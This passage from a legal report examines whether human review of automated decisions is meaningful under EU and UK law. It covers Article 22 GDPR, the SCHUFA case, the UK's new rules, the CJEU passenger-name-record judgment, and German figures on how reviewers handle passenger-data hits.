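The Amsterdam Court of Appeal also applied the test strictly in 2023. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers flagged by its systems for suspected fraud, and it said that employees on a risk team had reviewed the cases. The Amsterdam District Court had accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal found that Uber had failed to show that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic.

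### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The judges in the Uber case examined the people who took the final decision. *OQ v Land Hessen*, which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, concerned an earlier step. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for the data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

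The CJEU rejected that argument. It read "decision" broadly enough to cover the calculation of a score, because the GDPR's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". The Court readily found that the processing was solely automated, since SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling. For the effect on the person, it relied on the German court's finding that a bank almost always refuses the loan if the score is too low. When a third party "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself the automated decision.

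The Court was also concerned about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA. The bank might have to explain the score, but it generally wouldn't have the information to do so.

SCHUFA matters for human review because Article 22 can apply to the agency that produced a score even if a bank employee signs every refusal. But the judgment has a narrower basis than this may suggest. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. The CJEU did not say how often a third party has to follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it.

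The Court's later judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what the person may learn about the decision. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. The company could meet this duty by telling her how far different data about her would have changed the outcome, but not by sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

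Such an explanation would help someone whom a machine had wrongly selected for a search. If a traveller learned that a particular booking pattern had produced the hit, she could say why she had booked that way, which could give the reviewer the independent information that the file usually lacks. But the GDPR guarantees such an explanation only when the decision is automated within the meaning of Article 22, so a person may have a weaker right to one if a human reviewer took a real part in the decision.

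### Could a surveillance hit be a decision?

Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, a hit could meet at least part of the test. A traveller's risk score, much like a credit score, is a calculated prediction about a person, and software produces it without human involvement. It is uncertain whether the hit significantly affects the person before a reviewer confirms it.

One way to answer this is to look at the confirmation rate. If police act on 95% of the hits they receive, they draw strongly on the machine's output. But in the earlier example, even the deferential reviewer confirmed only about 31% of hits, far from "almost all cases". Oddly, this test makes a system that produces mostly false hits less likely to count as the decision-maker than an accurate one, even if its reviewers let thousands of errors through.

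A lawyer for someone on the list could reply that the choice of whom to examine is itself an automated decision, because officials scrutinize everyone the system flags and never open the files of the people it passes over. On this view, every case involves a solely automated decision, but the scrutiny would still have to be a significant effect for Article 22 to apply. Being questioned at a border or searched probably qualifies. It is much less clear that having an analyst open and close one's file within a minute does, if the person never knows about it. The Bundesverfassungsgericht considers even an automated comparison an interference with rights, but an interference can be too slight to meet the Article 22 threshold.

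The concern about a gap in protection is strong when one office screens the data and another acts on the hits, since the second office may not know why the first one's system selected someone. It is weaker when a single agency does everything, because that agency can't say that somebody else holds the explanation. A court might then ask whether the agency's own review was more than a formality.

### Police and intelligence services

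Most of this surveillance falls outside the GDPR. The EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive applies instead when police and other authorities process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decisions and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Article 11 also prohibits profiling that discriminates against people on the basis of sensitive data.

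The two rules share the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so the reasoning in SCHUFA could well carry over, but the consequences would differ. If a police hit counted as a decision, the state would need a law authorising it, and many states already have surveillance laws they could cite or amend. Human intervention would then be a minimum safeguard for an automated decision instead of a way to stay outside the rule.

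The right to human intervention is of little use to people who don't know that the system has flagged them. The directive's right of access doesn't include information about the logic of an automated decision, as the GDPR's does, so *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* doesn't apply directly. Its preamble does, however, list an explanation among the possible safeguards. EU law on airline passenger data separately bans adverse decisions taken only because of automated processing.

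Neither the GDPR nor the directive covers national security, which the EU treaties leave to the member states. Article 22 and Article 11 therefore do not bind an intelligence service that searches its own databases, although a national law may contain a similar rule. However, the CJEU held in 2020 that EU law does apply when a state requires telecommunications companies to retain their customers' data or pass it on, even for national security.

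### The United Kingdom's new rules

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a change from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls the new approach "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by Inside Privacy.

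Parallel rules apply to the police under sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. Section 50A writes the regulators' test into the statute by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision. This comes close to the CJEU's concern with how strongly people rely on a score, but it is only one factor.

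Before the change, UK police could take a significant decision by solely automated means only if the law required or authorised it. Section 50B now keeps that restriction only for decisions that use sensitive data, and it also allows those decisions if the person explicitly consents. Sensitive data include biometric data used to identify someone, so the restriction covers a decision based on a face match but usually not one based on number plates or phone locations.

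For other significant decisions, police may rely on automation alone if they provide the safeguards in section 50C. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. But police can drop all of these safeguards when necessary to avoid obstructing an investigation, to prevent or detect crime, or to protect public or national security. If they do, they must reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", with meaningful human involvement.

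An exemption makes sense because telling a suspect about an automated decision could alert them to a secret investigation. But it also changes what human review can do. If a system orders a car to be stopped because of its movements and an officer reviews the case the next day, the officer can delete the record and prevent another stop, but can't undo the first one. The driver may never learn that a machine made the decision, and so can't offer the innocent explanation that would clear them.

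Section 50D lets ministers specify what does and doesn't count as meaningful involvement, through regulations that Parliament must approve. They could use this power to rule out reviews that last only a few seconds, or to declare that a quick approval is enough.

The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March, which covers the general rules and refers police and intelligence services to separate guides. The legal publisher Chambers explains that, in recruitment, a human must be able to influence a decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Police who use the exemption need to involve a human only after the decision takes effect. The ICO's draft impact assessment acknowledges that organisations already apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the consultation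 was due to close on 29 May, with final guidance expected in the summer. The ICO appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026.

### The EU's proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission proposed its own changes in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its draft stated when a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing", instead of giving people a right not to be subject to such a decision. It also specified that a company could rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have taken the decision. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. But the list of exceptions stayed the same, so rewording the right may matter less than loosening the test for contracts.

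Member states were wary of the new wording. Their first compromise text, dated 20 February 2026, seemed to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's May draft reworded the article but still began with the data subject's "right not to be subject to a decision" of this kind. In June, EDRi reported that a group led by Germany and Poland had blocked the compromise.

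Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the member states' ambassadors finally agreed a negotiating position on 21 October. Coverage has concentrated on other parts of the package. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* discusses the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, but not Article 22. The May wording may not be the Council's final version. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament also has a position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects one in February. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the existing Article 22 remains in force.

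The proposal would make little immediate difference to surveillance, because states rely mainly on the exception for decisions authorised by law, which the Commission left in place. Police rules could change later, since the preamble to the Council's May draft says that the necessary changes to the Law Enforcement Directive should follow once the GDPR amendments are adopted.

### Does the rule reward a nominal human?

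The barristers' chambers Cloisters notes in its commentary on SCHUFA that the word "solely" has long worried lawyers. An organisation that fully automates a decision has to find an exception, provide safeguards and explain the logic, but it avoids these duties if it adds a reviewer whose involvement counts as meaningful. It therefore has an incentive to add the cheapest reviewer who will pass that test, and Article 22 gives it little reason to check whether the reviewer catches any errors.

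Defenders of the rule can reply that a decision is still "solely automated" if the human's role is nominal, and the Uber judgment supports them. Under the Working Party's test, review would not count if the employee approved every hit without reading it or if a manager forbade rejections.

The harder cases involve reviewers who do their job honestly and still defer to the machine, as even very experienced radiologists often did in the mammogram study. A regulator would almost certainly consider their involvement meaningful, because the test mostly concerns a reviewer's powers and working conditions. The test can therefore exclude token review without showing that the remaining review works.

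SCHUFA provides a better answer in principle because its test depends on how much people rely on the output. The US government's test for "high-impact" AI is similar, since it depends on whether an output is a "principal basis" for a decision. But confirmation rates are a poor measure of reliance, and planted false hits would test it more directly.

Somebody also has to bring the case. OQ knew that a lender had refused her, and Uber's drivers knew that they had lost their accounts. People whom a surveillance system selects in secret usually have no such event to complain about. Enforcing the "meaningful" test for them depends on a regulator or court that can inspect the agency's records without a complaint.

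Both the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive make it easier for such a body to act, because they require organisations to be able to show that they comply with data protection principles. Uber lost partly because it couldn't show what its reviewers had contributed. If regulators held police to the same standard, a force that had never measured how many false hits its officers reject would struggle to prove that their review was meaningful.

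## The EU court's rules for reviewing passenger-data hits

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR) to manage the booking. The record includes the passenger's name, contact details, travel dates, itinerary, payment details and baggage information, along with details of anyone travelling on the same booking. The CJEU considered the use of these records in *Ligue des droits humains*, a case named after the Belgian human rights group that brought it. Its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) finds that the details together can show a person's travel habits, relationships and finances, and sometimes their diet or state of health, although some reveal little by themselves.

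The EU's 2016 Passenger Name Record Directive requires airlines to send passenger records to the authorities for every flight between the EU and a country outside it. Member states may extend the system to flights within the EU. In each state, a national office called the Passenger Information Unit receives the records and screens them before the passengers arrive or depart. The system is meant to fight terrorism and serious crime. The directive defines serious crime as a list of offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

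The unit can compare the records with databases of people and objects that the authorities are looking for, which produces list matches, or apply "pre-determined criteria", which produces pattern matches. An invented example of a criterion is a one-way ticket, bought with cash the day before departure, on a route that drug couriers often use. EU lawmakers wanted this screening to identify people whom nobody had suspected before.

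Before a hit goes to the police or another authority, a member of the unit's staff must review it individually "by non-automated means" and decide whether that authority needs to take action. The authority may not base a decision that significantly affects the passenger solely on the automated result. The CJEU relied heavily on the unit's review when it upheld the directive.

### The 2017 opinion on Canada

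The CJEU first required this kind of review for passenger data in Opinion 1/15, in July 2017. The EU and Canada had signed an agreement on passenger data in 2014, and the European Parliament had asked the Court whether it was compatible with fundamental rights. The Court found that the EU could not conclude the agreement in that form.

The Court's reasoning about automated analysis was short. How seriously the analysis interferes with people's rights depends mostly on the models, criteria and databases that the authorities use. Since the analysis applies pre-established models to unverified data, it always has some margin of error. A person must therefore re-examine each positive result before the authorities take any measure that harms the passenger. In 2020 the Court extended this rule to automated analysis of phone and internet records (Biltgen, 2024, *Transparency and Human Oversight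 of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*). François Biltgen was one of the judges who decided *Ligue des droits humains*.

Opinion 1/15 treats review as a way to correct errors, but an older case that Biltgen describes shows that an accurate hit can still be a poor reason to act. Spain had refused to admit two Algerians, both married to Spanish citizens, because German authorities had entered alerts about them in the Schengen Information System, a database shared by European border and police authorities. The alerts included no reasons. Both did concern the right people, so an officer who only compared names and passports would have confirmed the hits. The Court ruled in 2006 that Spain should first have checked whether each person posed a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat. It also expected the country that issued an alert to supply the information needed for that check.

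Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the Court in the Spanish case, warned that if an alert is unlawful, every country that acts on it automatically repeats the violation. List matches are easier to review than pattern matches, but mainly when the reviewer is checking identity. A reviewer who also has to decide whether someone is dangerous needs to know why the person is on the list.

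### Five out of six

*Ligue des droits humains* began as a challenge to the Belgian law that put the directive into effect. Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the CJEU whether the directive itself was valid. The CJEU described the interference with passengers' rights as "undeniably serious", because the system subjects everyone who flies to continuous and untargeted surveillance. Individual review found that at least five out of six people whom the automated screening identified in 2018 and 2019 were false positives, according to a European Commission document that the court cites in paragraph 106.

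This figure is the share of flagged people whom the reviewers cleared, not the software's error rate. If the software flagged 600 people and reviewers cleared 500, the other 100 were not necessarily terrorists or criminals. The software's true error rate would be higher if reviewers failed to clear innocent people, and lower if they cleared real targets. The figure also combines list matches with pattern matches, which are harder to check.

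If the units rejected at least five in six hits, they confirmed at most about 17%. In the earlier example, the careful reviewer confirmed about 6% of hits and the deferential one about 31%, so we can't tell from the Commission's figure which type of reviewer the units have, only that they weren't approving everything. Review also has a drawback, noted in paragraph 106, because everyone flagged by the screening has their data carefully analysed. An official had to study each wrongly flagged traveller's booking to find out that it was innocent.

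The Court then asked whether such an error-prone system was suitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime. It held in paragraph 123 that false positives and missed targets limited the system's suitability but did not make it unsuitable, because the screening had already identified passengers who presented a risk. This is a low standard, much like the one that Germany's Constitutional Court applied to number plate readers. The Court added in paragraph 124 that, given the number of false positives, the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the later human check working properly.

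This makes the quality of review a legal question as well as a practical one. If a passenger could prove that a unit's reviewers spent only seconds on each file, or forwarded most of the fictitious innocent people in a test, that would count against the suitability of the whole system. But the Court cited no evidence of how well reviewers perform. It observed that the directive provides for review and said that these provisions contribute to the system's objectives. Green's criticism applies because the Court treated a duty to review hits as a reason to think that the review works. The high rejection rate gives the Court some support, but it does not show whether the reviewers cleared the right people.

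### Systems that learn

In the judgment's best-known passage, on artificial intelligence, the Court held that the directive excludes machine-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review. It reasoned in paragraph 194 that such criteria are not "pre-determined". In paragraph 195, it added that because the technology is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone. Individual review could then become redundant, and passengers could lose their right to an effective remedy in court because they would have difficulty showing that the result was discriminatory.

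The point about review is sound, because a reviewer who can't find out why a system chose a passenger has no specific claim to check. The reviewer can either assess the booking from scratch, usually with less data than the system used in training, or accept the system's choice, and neither is much of a safeguard.

It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a trained model that no longer changes. Paragraph 194 excludes systems that can modify themselves, but the Court's reason, in paragraph 195, is mostly that their results can be opaque. Suppose an agency trains a neural network on past smuggling cases, fixes its parameters, tests it and then uses it to screen passengers. The network can't modify itself, so it seems to fall outside the wording of paragraph 194. But it may combine hundreds of features in a way nobody can follow, in which case the concern in paragraph 195 applies in full.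 Conversely, a simple points system that adjusted its own weights every week would fall within paragraph 194, even though anyone could read the current weights.

Verfassungsblog (2023) calls the exact scope of the prohibition debatable but considers it clear that the Court insists on meaningful human involvement. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* describes the passage as limiting the use of self-learning algorithms in developing the criteria. On that reading, how officials arrived at a criterion could matter, as well as whether a machine can change it later.

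The most plausible reading is that the judgment doesn't exclude fixed models as such, but that an opaque one would fail its other requirements. Criteria must take account of exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones (paragraph 200). Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work (paragraph 210), and a court must be able to examine them (paragraph 211). A neural network with fixed parameters would have trouble meeting any of these requirements. Officials could meet all of them if they used a machine-learning tool to find a short list of conditions in old cases, then checked those conditions, wrote them down and adopted them.

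An agency might add software that explains each hit, but the explanation would have to give the real reason for it. In the experiments, explanations also did little to help people catch errors.

### What the reviewer must do

Paragraphs 203 to 207 of the judgment require staff to examine every hit individually, whether it came from a database or from criteria, to find false positives and exclude discriminatory results. Staff may pass a hit on only if they find something that could give rise to a reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism or serious crime. The offence must also have an objective link with air travel, though the link can be indirect, as when someone flies abroad to prepare an attack or escape prosecution.

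Member states must give reviewers clear rules, and the units must set objective review criteria so that staff decide similar cases in the same way. The units must also keep records of all processing, including the individual reviews, so that others can check whether it was lawful. They need enough staff and resources for the work (paragraph 180). Many of these duties resemble those the EDPS would place on organisations. The Court did not require the units to measure how many errors their reviewers catch, although the records could help them do so.

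Reasonable suspicion is a demanding standard, and it is hard to apply to pattern matches. When a passenger matches a list, the reason for the alert may supply the suspicion, but for a pattern match the reviewer starts from the fact that a booking meets the criteria. The Court said in paragraph 198 that the criteria must themselves target people who might reasonably be suspected. That makes it easy to argue in a circle, by saying that the passenger is suspicious because she meets the criteria and that the criteria are lawful because they pick out suspicious people.

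To avoid circular reasoning, the reviewer has to find information that the criteria did not include. This might be an innocent explanation, such as an employer that books last-minute tickets for all its staff, or a fact that strengthens the suspicion. The judgment doesn't specify where reviewers should look for this information. It limits the databases that the units may use in automated comparisons, mainly to prevent the units from building detailed profiles of people just because they fly. These limits protect privacy, but similar limits on reviewers would leave them with little independent information.

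Reviewers also work for the office whose results they check. The units set the screening criteria together with the authorities that receive the hits. The Court was stricter about requests for stored data. If the police later ask a unit for a passenger's record, a court or an independent authority not involved in the investigation must normally approve the request first. Nobody independent looks at a hit before the police receive it. This difference is defensible on practical grounds, because judges could hardly examine every hit before a plane lands.

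### Discrimination, one file at a time

Criteria may not be based on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or political opinions. Under paragraph 197 of the Court's judgment, this ban also covers indirect discrimination, where a neutrally worded criterion puts people with one of these characteristics at a particular disadvantage. Reviewers must look for such discrimination when they examine hits, but they probably can't do this alone.

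Indirect discrimination usually shows up in the rates at which groups are flagged, not in individual files. Suppose a million passengers belong to a majority group and 100,000 to a minority, and that none of them is a criminal. A criterion flags one in 1,000 of the majority and five in 1,000 of the minority, so reviewers receive 1,000 files on majority passengers and 500 on minority passengers. Two-thirds of the hits concern the majority, so nothing may seem wrong, yet an innocent minority passenger is five times as likely to be flagged. To notice the disparity, reviewers would need to know how many people in each group the system had not flagged, but they see only the files of those it did.

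A reviewer can catch a blatant case, such as a family that stood out only because it was travelling on a pilgrimage. To catch less obvious discrimination, someone has to compare hit rates across groups. The judgment allows for this by giving each unit's data protection officer access to the criteria and databases and letting the national data protection authority audit them. However, the directive forbids units to process data that reveal ethnicity or religion, which makes the comparison difficult. Nationality is in the records and could serve as a rough substitute, but it would miss discrimination against citizens who belong to a minority.

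### Whose result counts, and who can challenge it

Once a hit reaches the police, paragraph 208 requires them to take the result of the human review into account and, where applicable, to prefer it to the automated result. If the reviewer finds no grounds for suspicion, the unit shouldn't forward the hit, so the rule matters more when the reviewer confirms only part of the automated result or notes doubts that the police would rather ignore.

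If the reviewer has deferred to the machine, giving the human result priority means the police receive the machine's conclusion presented as a colleague's judgment. The face-matching experiments suggest that the police's own decision may then add little scrutiny to the reviewer's.

Under paragraphs 210 and 211, the authorities must make sure the passenger can understand how the criteria, the programs and the review criteria work, so that she can decide whether to go to court. They don't have to reveal the criteria themselves at this stage. Once a case is in court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless this would threaten state security.

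These rights go further than the Law Enforcement Directive's ordinary right of access. They also provide a second justification for excluding opaque systems, since a court can't examine reasons that nobody can reconstruct. But the rights are hard to use in practice. A passenger whom border police question at length may guess that something in her booking prompted it, but she may just as easily think it was chance. A passenger whom a reviewer has cleared will normally have no decision to challenge, even though an official has read her file.

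### Can a later check justify screening everyone?

EDRi complained in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) that the Court had found the directive compatible with fundamental rights. A critic can add that human review comes too late to help most passengers because it can't undo the scan.

The Court would agree with part of this, since it held in paragraph 96 that giving personal data to an authority is an interference whatever happens to the data afterwards, and whether or not the person suffers any inconvenience. Human review therefore doesn't remove the interference with unflagged passengers, and the Court relied on a different reason, from Opinion 1/15, to accept it. The screening is meant to find unknown suspects among all passengers, so leaving out certain groups or places of origin could defeat its purpose and show people how to avoid it.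 On this basis, the Court accepted the screening of everyone who flies into or out of the EU (paragraph 162).

This argument would also support screening train passengers, messages and car rentals, since unknown suspects use those too and a search for unknown people is always less complete if it leaves someone out. The Court didn't take the argument that far. For flights within the EU, a state may screen all passengers only if it faces a terrorist threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The screening must be limited in time and subject to review by a court or an independent body. Without such a threat, the state must choose particular routes, travel patterns or airports for which it has specific indications.

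Yet a smuggler can take a flight within the EU, such as Madrid to Rome, as well as one from outside it, such as Bogotá to Madrid. Defenders of the distinction between internal and external flights can reply that states check people at external borders anyway, and that screening in advance speeds up those checks, as the Court noted. The directive also made screening compulsory only for external flights. These are reasons to expect checks at an external border, but they don't show that a person who crosses one is more likely to be dangerous.

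The Court also reduced the burden on unflagged passengers through limits that do not depend on human review. It confined the units to databases of people and objects sought or under alert, excluded ordinary crime, and ruled out keeping every passenger's data for the five years the directive allows. After six months, a unit may keep a record only if objective evidence connects the passenger with terrorism or serious crime. Careful review could not replace these limits, because the software never selects the great majority of passengers for review.

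On the most defensible reading of the judgment, human review makes the hits usable and spares many wrongly flagged people from police attention, but it doesn't justify collecting everybody's data. Whether screening everyone is justified depends on the importance of the aim, the lack of a narrower method and the limits on the data. So a reader who rejects the Court's argument about unknown suspects has no reason to accept it just because the reviewers are good.

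Critics and defenders also disagree about the Court's method. The Court upheld the directive by applying the rule that judges should, where possible, interpret an EU law in a way that keeps it valid. The title of European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* suggests a repair, while *A Directive altered beyond recognition* suggests something closer to a rewrite. As a result of this method, many of the safeguards appear in the judgment but not in the text of the directive, and they protect passengers only if each state changes its own law and practice.

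### The German court's thresholds

In February 2023, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on the law authorising the Hesse police's data-analysis software and on a similar law in Hamburg. Like the EU court in Opinion 1/15, the German judges began by asking how far the data and methods determine the severity of the interference, but they reached a different conclusion about when the police need grounds for suspicion.

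If a law lets the police analyse large amounts of data with few limits on the methods, the German court requires at least an identifiable danger to especially important interests, such as life or liberty, before the analysis begins. Lawmakers can set a lower threshold if they restrict the data and methods enough to make the interference less severe. The Hamburg and Hesse laws both failed because they allowed far-reaching analysis without a sufficient threshold. The court declared Hamburg's provision void and let Hesse keep using its own, under restrictions, until the end of September 2023 at the latest.

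For flights across the EU's external borders, the CJEU lets the software run on everyone and asks the reviewer to find reasonable suspicion afterwards. Under the stricter German standard, officers need concrete grounds before they run the software. This protects people whom the system would never flag, which later review can't do. But an agency that must wait for an identifiable danger can't routinely search all travellers for unknown suspects, so applying the German threshold to passenger data would defeat much of the directive's purpose.

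The difference is smaller than it first appears, because the two courts reviewed different systems. Police in Hesse could use many kinds of records about suspects, witnesses and victims, while the passenger units use a fixed set of booking data. The CJEU, too, barred the units from using those data as search terms for data mining in intelligence databases.

The German court also cited the CJEU's passage on opacity. It warned that learning systems may move further from their original human programming, until officials can no longer trace their results and the state loses control of them. The court didn't exclude such systems, but it held that using them can make the interference more severe, in which case lawmakers must set stricter conditions. This approach avoids the question of whether a model has stopped changing, because an opaque model with fixed parameters can be as hard to check as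 one that keeps learning. But it gives agencies less certainty about what they may buy.

### Slow changes in national law

In March 2025, almost three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* found "a substantial lack of implementation efforts" across the member states, though some had begun to adapt. The Board noted that the earlier practice had affected millions of people and had partly failed to comply with the directive as the Court interpreted it.

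The Court required reviewers to find reasonable suspicion before they forward a hit. The European Data Protection Board's statement goes further. It wants the same standard to apply before the screening starts, so that the facts and evidence behind the targeting of travellers can already support a reasonable suspicion. A police officer's subjective expectation that a criterion will be useful isn't enough. The Board regards the reviewer's check as an additional safeguard.

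This would bring the EU rules closer to the German approach and reduce the number of hits. Better criteria also remove false positives that reviewers might miss. But few combinations of booking details justify suspicion by themselves, so if authorities took the Board's position literally, they might have to abandon many of their criteria.

The statement is less strict about flights within the EU. A small country with few airports may end up screening nearly all of them, even without a terrorist threat, provided it has assessed the flights individually and limited the period and scope of the screening. The Board recommends a new assessment at least every six months. EU regulations on advance passenger information (the identity and flight data that airlines collect at check-in) now also contain criteria for choosing these flights.

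Belgium had to respond sooner than most countries because the case came from its Constitutional Court. One problem was that the Belgian law let authorities process passenger data for the intelligence services' monitoring activities. The CJEU held that the directive's list of purposes is exhaustive and covers only terrorism and serious crime, and it left the Belgian judges to check whether their law went beyond that list. In October 2023 the Constitutional Court annulled parts of the law.

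### The new agreement with Canada

On 4 October 2024, the EU and Canada signed a replacement for the agreement that Opinion 1/15 had blocked, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union sign agreement to enhance border security* (2024). Earlier that year, the EDPS had concluded that the draft contained the necessary safeguards, but made several recommendations on how to interpret and apply it, according to eucrim's *PNR Agreement with Canada Signed*.

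Article 15 of the *Agreement between Canada and the European Union on the transfer and processing* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) requires Canada to use specific, reliable and non-discriminatory models that target people who might be under reasonable suspicion. The databases must be reliable, up to date and limited to those Canada uses for the agreement's purposes. Canada may not make a decision that significantly harms someone "solely on the basis of automated processing".

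Article 15 is less detailed on human review than the case law. Unlike Opinion 1/15, it doesn't expressly require a person to re-examine each hit, and it doesn't describe what the reviewer should look for. It relies on the word "solely", which has the same weakness here as in Article 22 of the GDPR. It also doesn't mention self-learning systems. European lawyers could argue that the term "pre-established" models excludes such systems, for the reason the CJEU gave for "pre-determined" criteria, but that reading wouldn't bind a Canadian court.

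The agreement has a stronger rule on notifying passengers. If Canada uses or discloses a passenger's stored data in certain ways, it must make reasonable efforts to notify the person in writing once this would no longer endanger an investigation, and explain how to seek redress. This could help because people rarely know they have a decision to challenge.

The European Parliament consented to the EU-Canada passenger-data agreement on 12 March 2025, and the Council concluded it for the EU on 14 April, leaving Canada to ratify it (Wahl, 2025, *Council Concluded EU-Canada PNR Agreement*). After Parliament's approval, Parliament's rapporteur, Nikola Minchev, defended the agreement as giving authorities the tools they need while ensuring strict safeguards on data protection and discrimination. The Canadian government presented the treaty to the House of Commons on 15 September 2025 (openparliament.ca,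 2025).

The EU's passenger-data agreement with Canada appears not to have entered into force by early December 2026. Similar agreements with Iceland and Switzerland took effect on 1 December, but Nandkeolyar's *New EU passenger data rules for Iceland and Switzerland* lists the Canadian one only as signed.

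## What reviewers did with passenger-data hits in Germany

Germany publishes some of the evidence about reviewers' work that the EU court's judgment lacks. The opposition party Die Linke regularly asks the federal government (Bundesregierung) about passenger data, and the written answers go back to the system's first year. They cover the German Passenger Information Unit, part of the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA).

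### From 177 million passengers to 12,819 measures

In 2025 the German system processed 627.9 million records on about 176.9 million passengers, according to the Bundesregierung's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). Airlines can send several records for the same trip, and the passenger total includes frequent flyers more than once. Comparing the records with police databases produced 242,427 cases, and comparing them with patterns produced 4,615. Together, that is about one case for every 700 passengers counted. A case combines all the hits on one passenger for one flight.

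The unit's staff reviewed all of these cases. They confirmed 100,406, about 41%, and passed them on to the responsible authorities. They rejected the rest, about 146,600.

Three-quarters of the referrals, 76,204, came from searches for objects, which seem to be mostly travel documents. The government has no evaluation of what happened after these referrals. Some may have been correct matches that led to no further action, for instance if someone reported a passport lost, found it and flew with it.

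That leaves roughly 24,200 referrals that presumably concerned people. Police and customs officers took 12,819 measures as a result. They made 5,408 open checks and 2,549 covert checks or observations, recorded 2,848 people whose whereabouts an authority wanted to know, refused entry to 458 people and arrested 1,556, or about one passenger in 114,000.

The government counts a measure only if officers met the passenger and found that he or she was the wanted person. This airport check is a second human review, and its results could show how often the unit's reviewers had confirmed the wrong person. But the published figures don't break down why about 11,400 referrals led to no recorded measure. Some passengers will have booked but not flown, officers will have missed others, and some will have been the wrong people. The figure of 24,200 is approximate because it was calculated by subtracting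 referrals from cases, and the unit can forward up to five hits in one case.

A wrong confirmation can also affect someone officers never stop. The unit normally deletes passenger data after six months, but since December 2023 it has been able to keep data that led to a confirmed list match for up to five years.

### How much time reviewers have

The unit had 100 filled posts in June 2026. Dividing the 2025 cases among them gives about 2,470 per post. If every employee reviewed hits, that would be roughly 11 cases per working day, with a little over 40 minutes for each. If only half the staff reviewed hits, each case would still get about 20 minutes, far more than the 50 seconds in the earlier example of one person clearing 10,090 hits in a month.

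The average probably overstates the time available. The unit also received 7,120 requests in 2025 to search stored passenger data, almost twice as many as in 2023. Some cases will take much longer than others, and reviewers have deadlines because airlines first send the data only one or two days before departure. Even so, these figures don't suggest that German reviewers have to approve hits without reading them.

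In June 2024, the unit had filled 95 of its 132 posts, according to the German government's *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union*. By October 2025 it had no vacancies, but only because the government had cut the number of posts to 93.

### Why the confirmation rate rose

At first, reviewers rejected almost all the hits, confirming 277 of the 94,098 that the system produced between its start in summer 2018 and spring 2019. The confirmation rate has since risen to about 41%, but the government has changed what it counts.

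| Period | Machine results | Confirmed | Confirmation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2018 to spring 2019 | 94,098 hits | 277 | 0.3% |
| 2019 | 111,588 hits | 1,960 | 1.8% |
| 2020, first count | 78,179 hits | 5,347 | 6.8% |
| 2020, later count | 237,700 hits | 24,561 cases | 10.3% |
| 2021 | 309,696 hits | 46,958 cases | 15.2% |
| 2022 | 441,608 hits | 87,845 cases | 19.9% |
| 2023 | 383,778 hits | 68,856 cases | 17.9% |
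| 2024 | 214,240 cases | 89,982 cases | 42.0% |
| 2025 | 247,042 cases | 100,406 cases | 40.6% |

The year 2020 appears twice because the government gave two very different sets of figures for it. The higher figures come from the Bundesregierung's *Umsetzung des Urteils des Europäischen Gerichtshofs zur Anwendung der Flugpassagierdaten-Richtlinie in Deutschland*, published in August 2022. The confirmed cases in that document include searches for documents as well as people, which may explain much of the difference.

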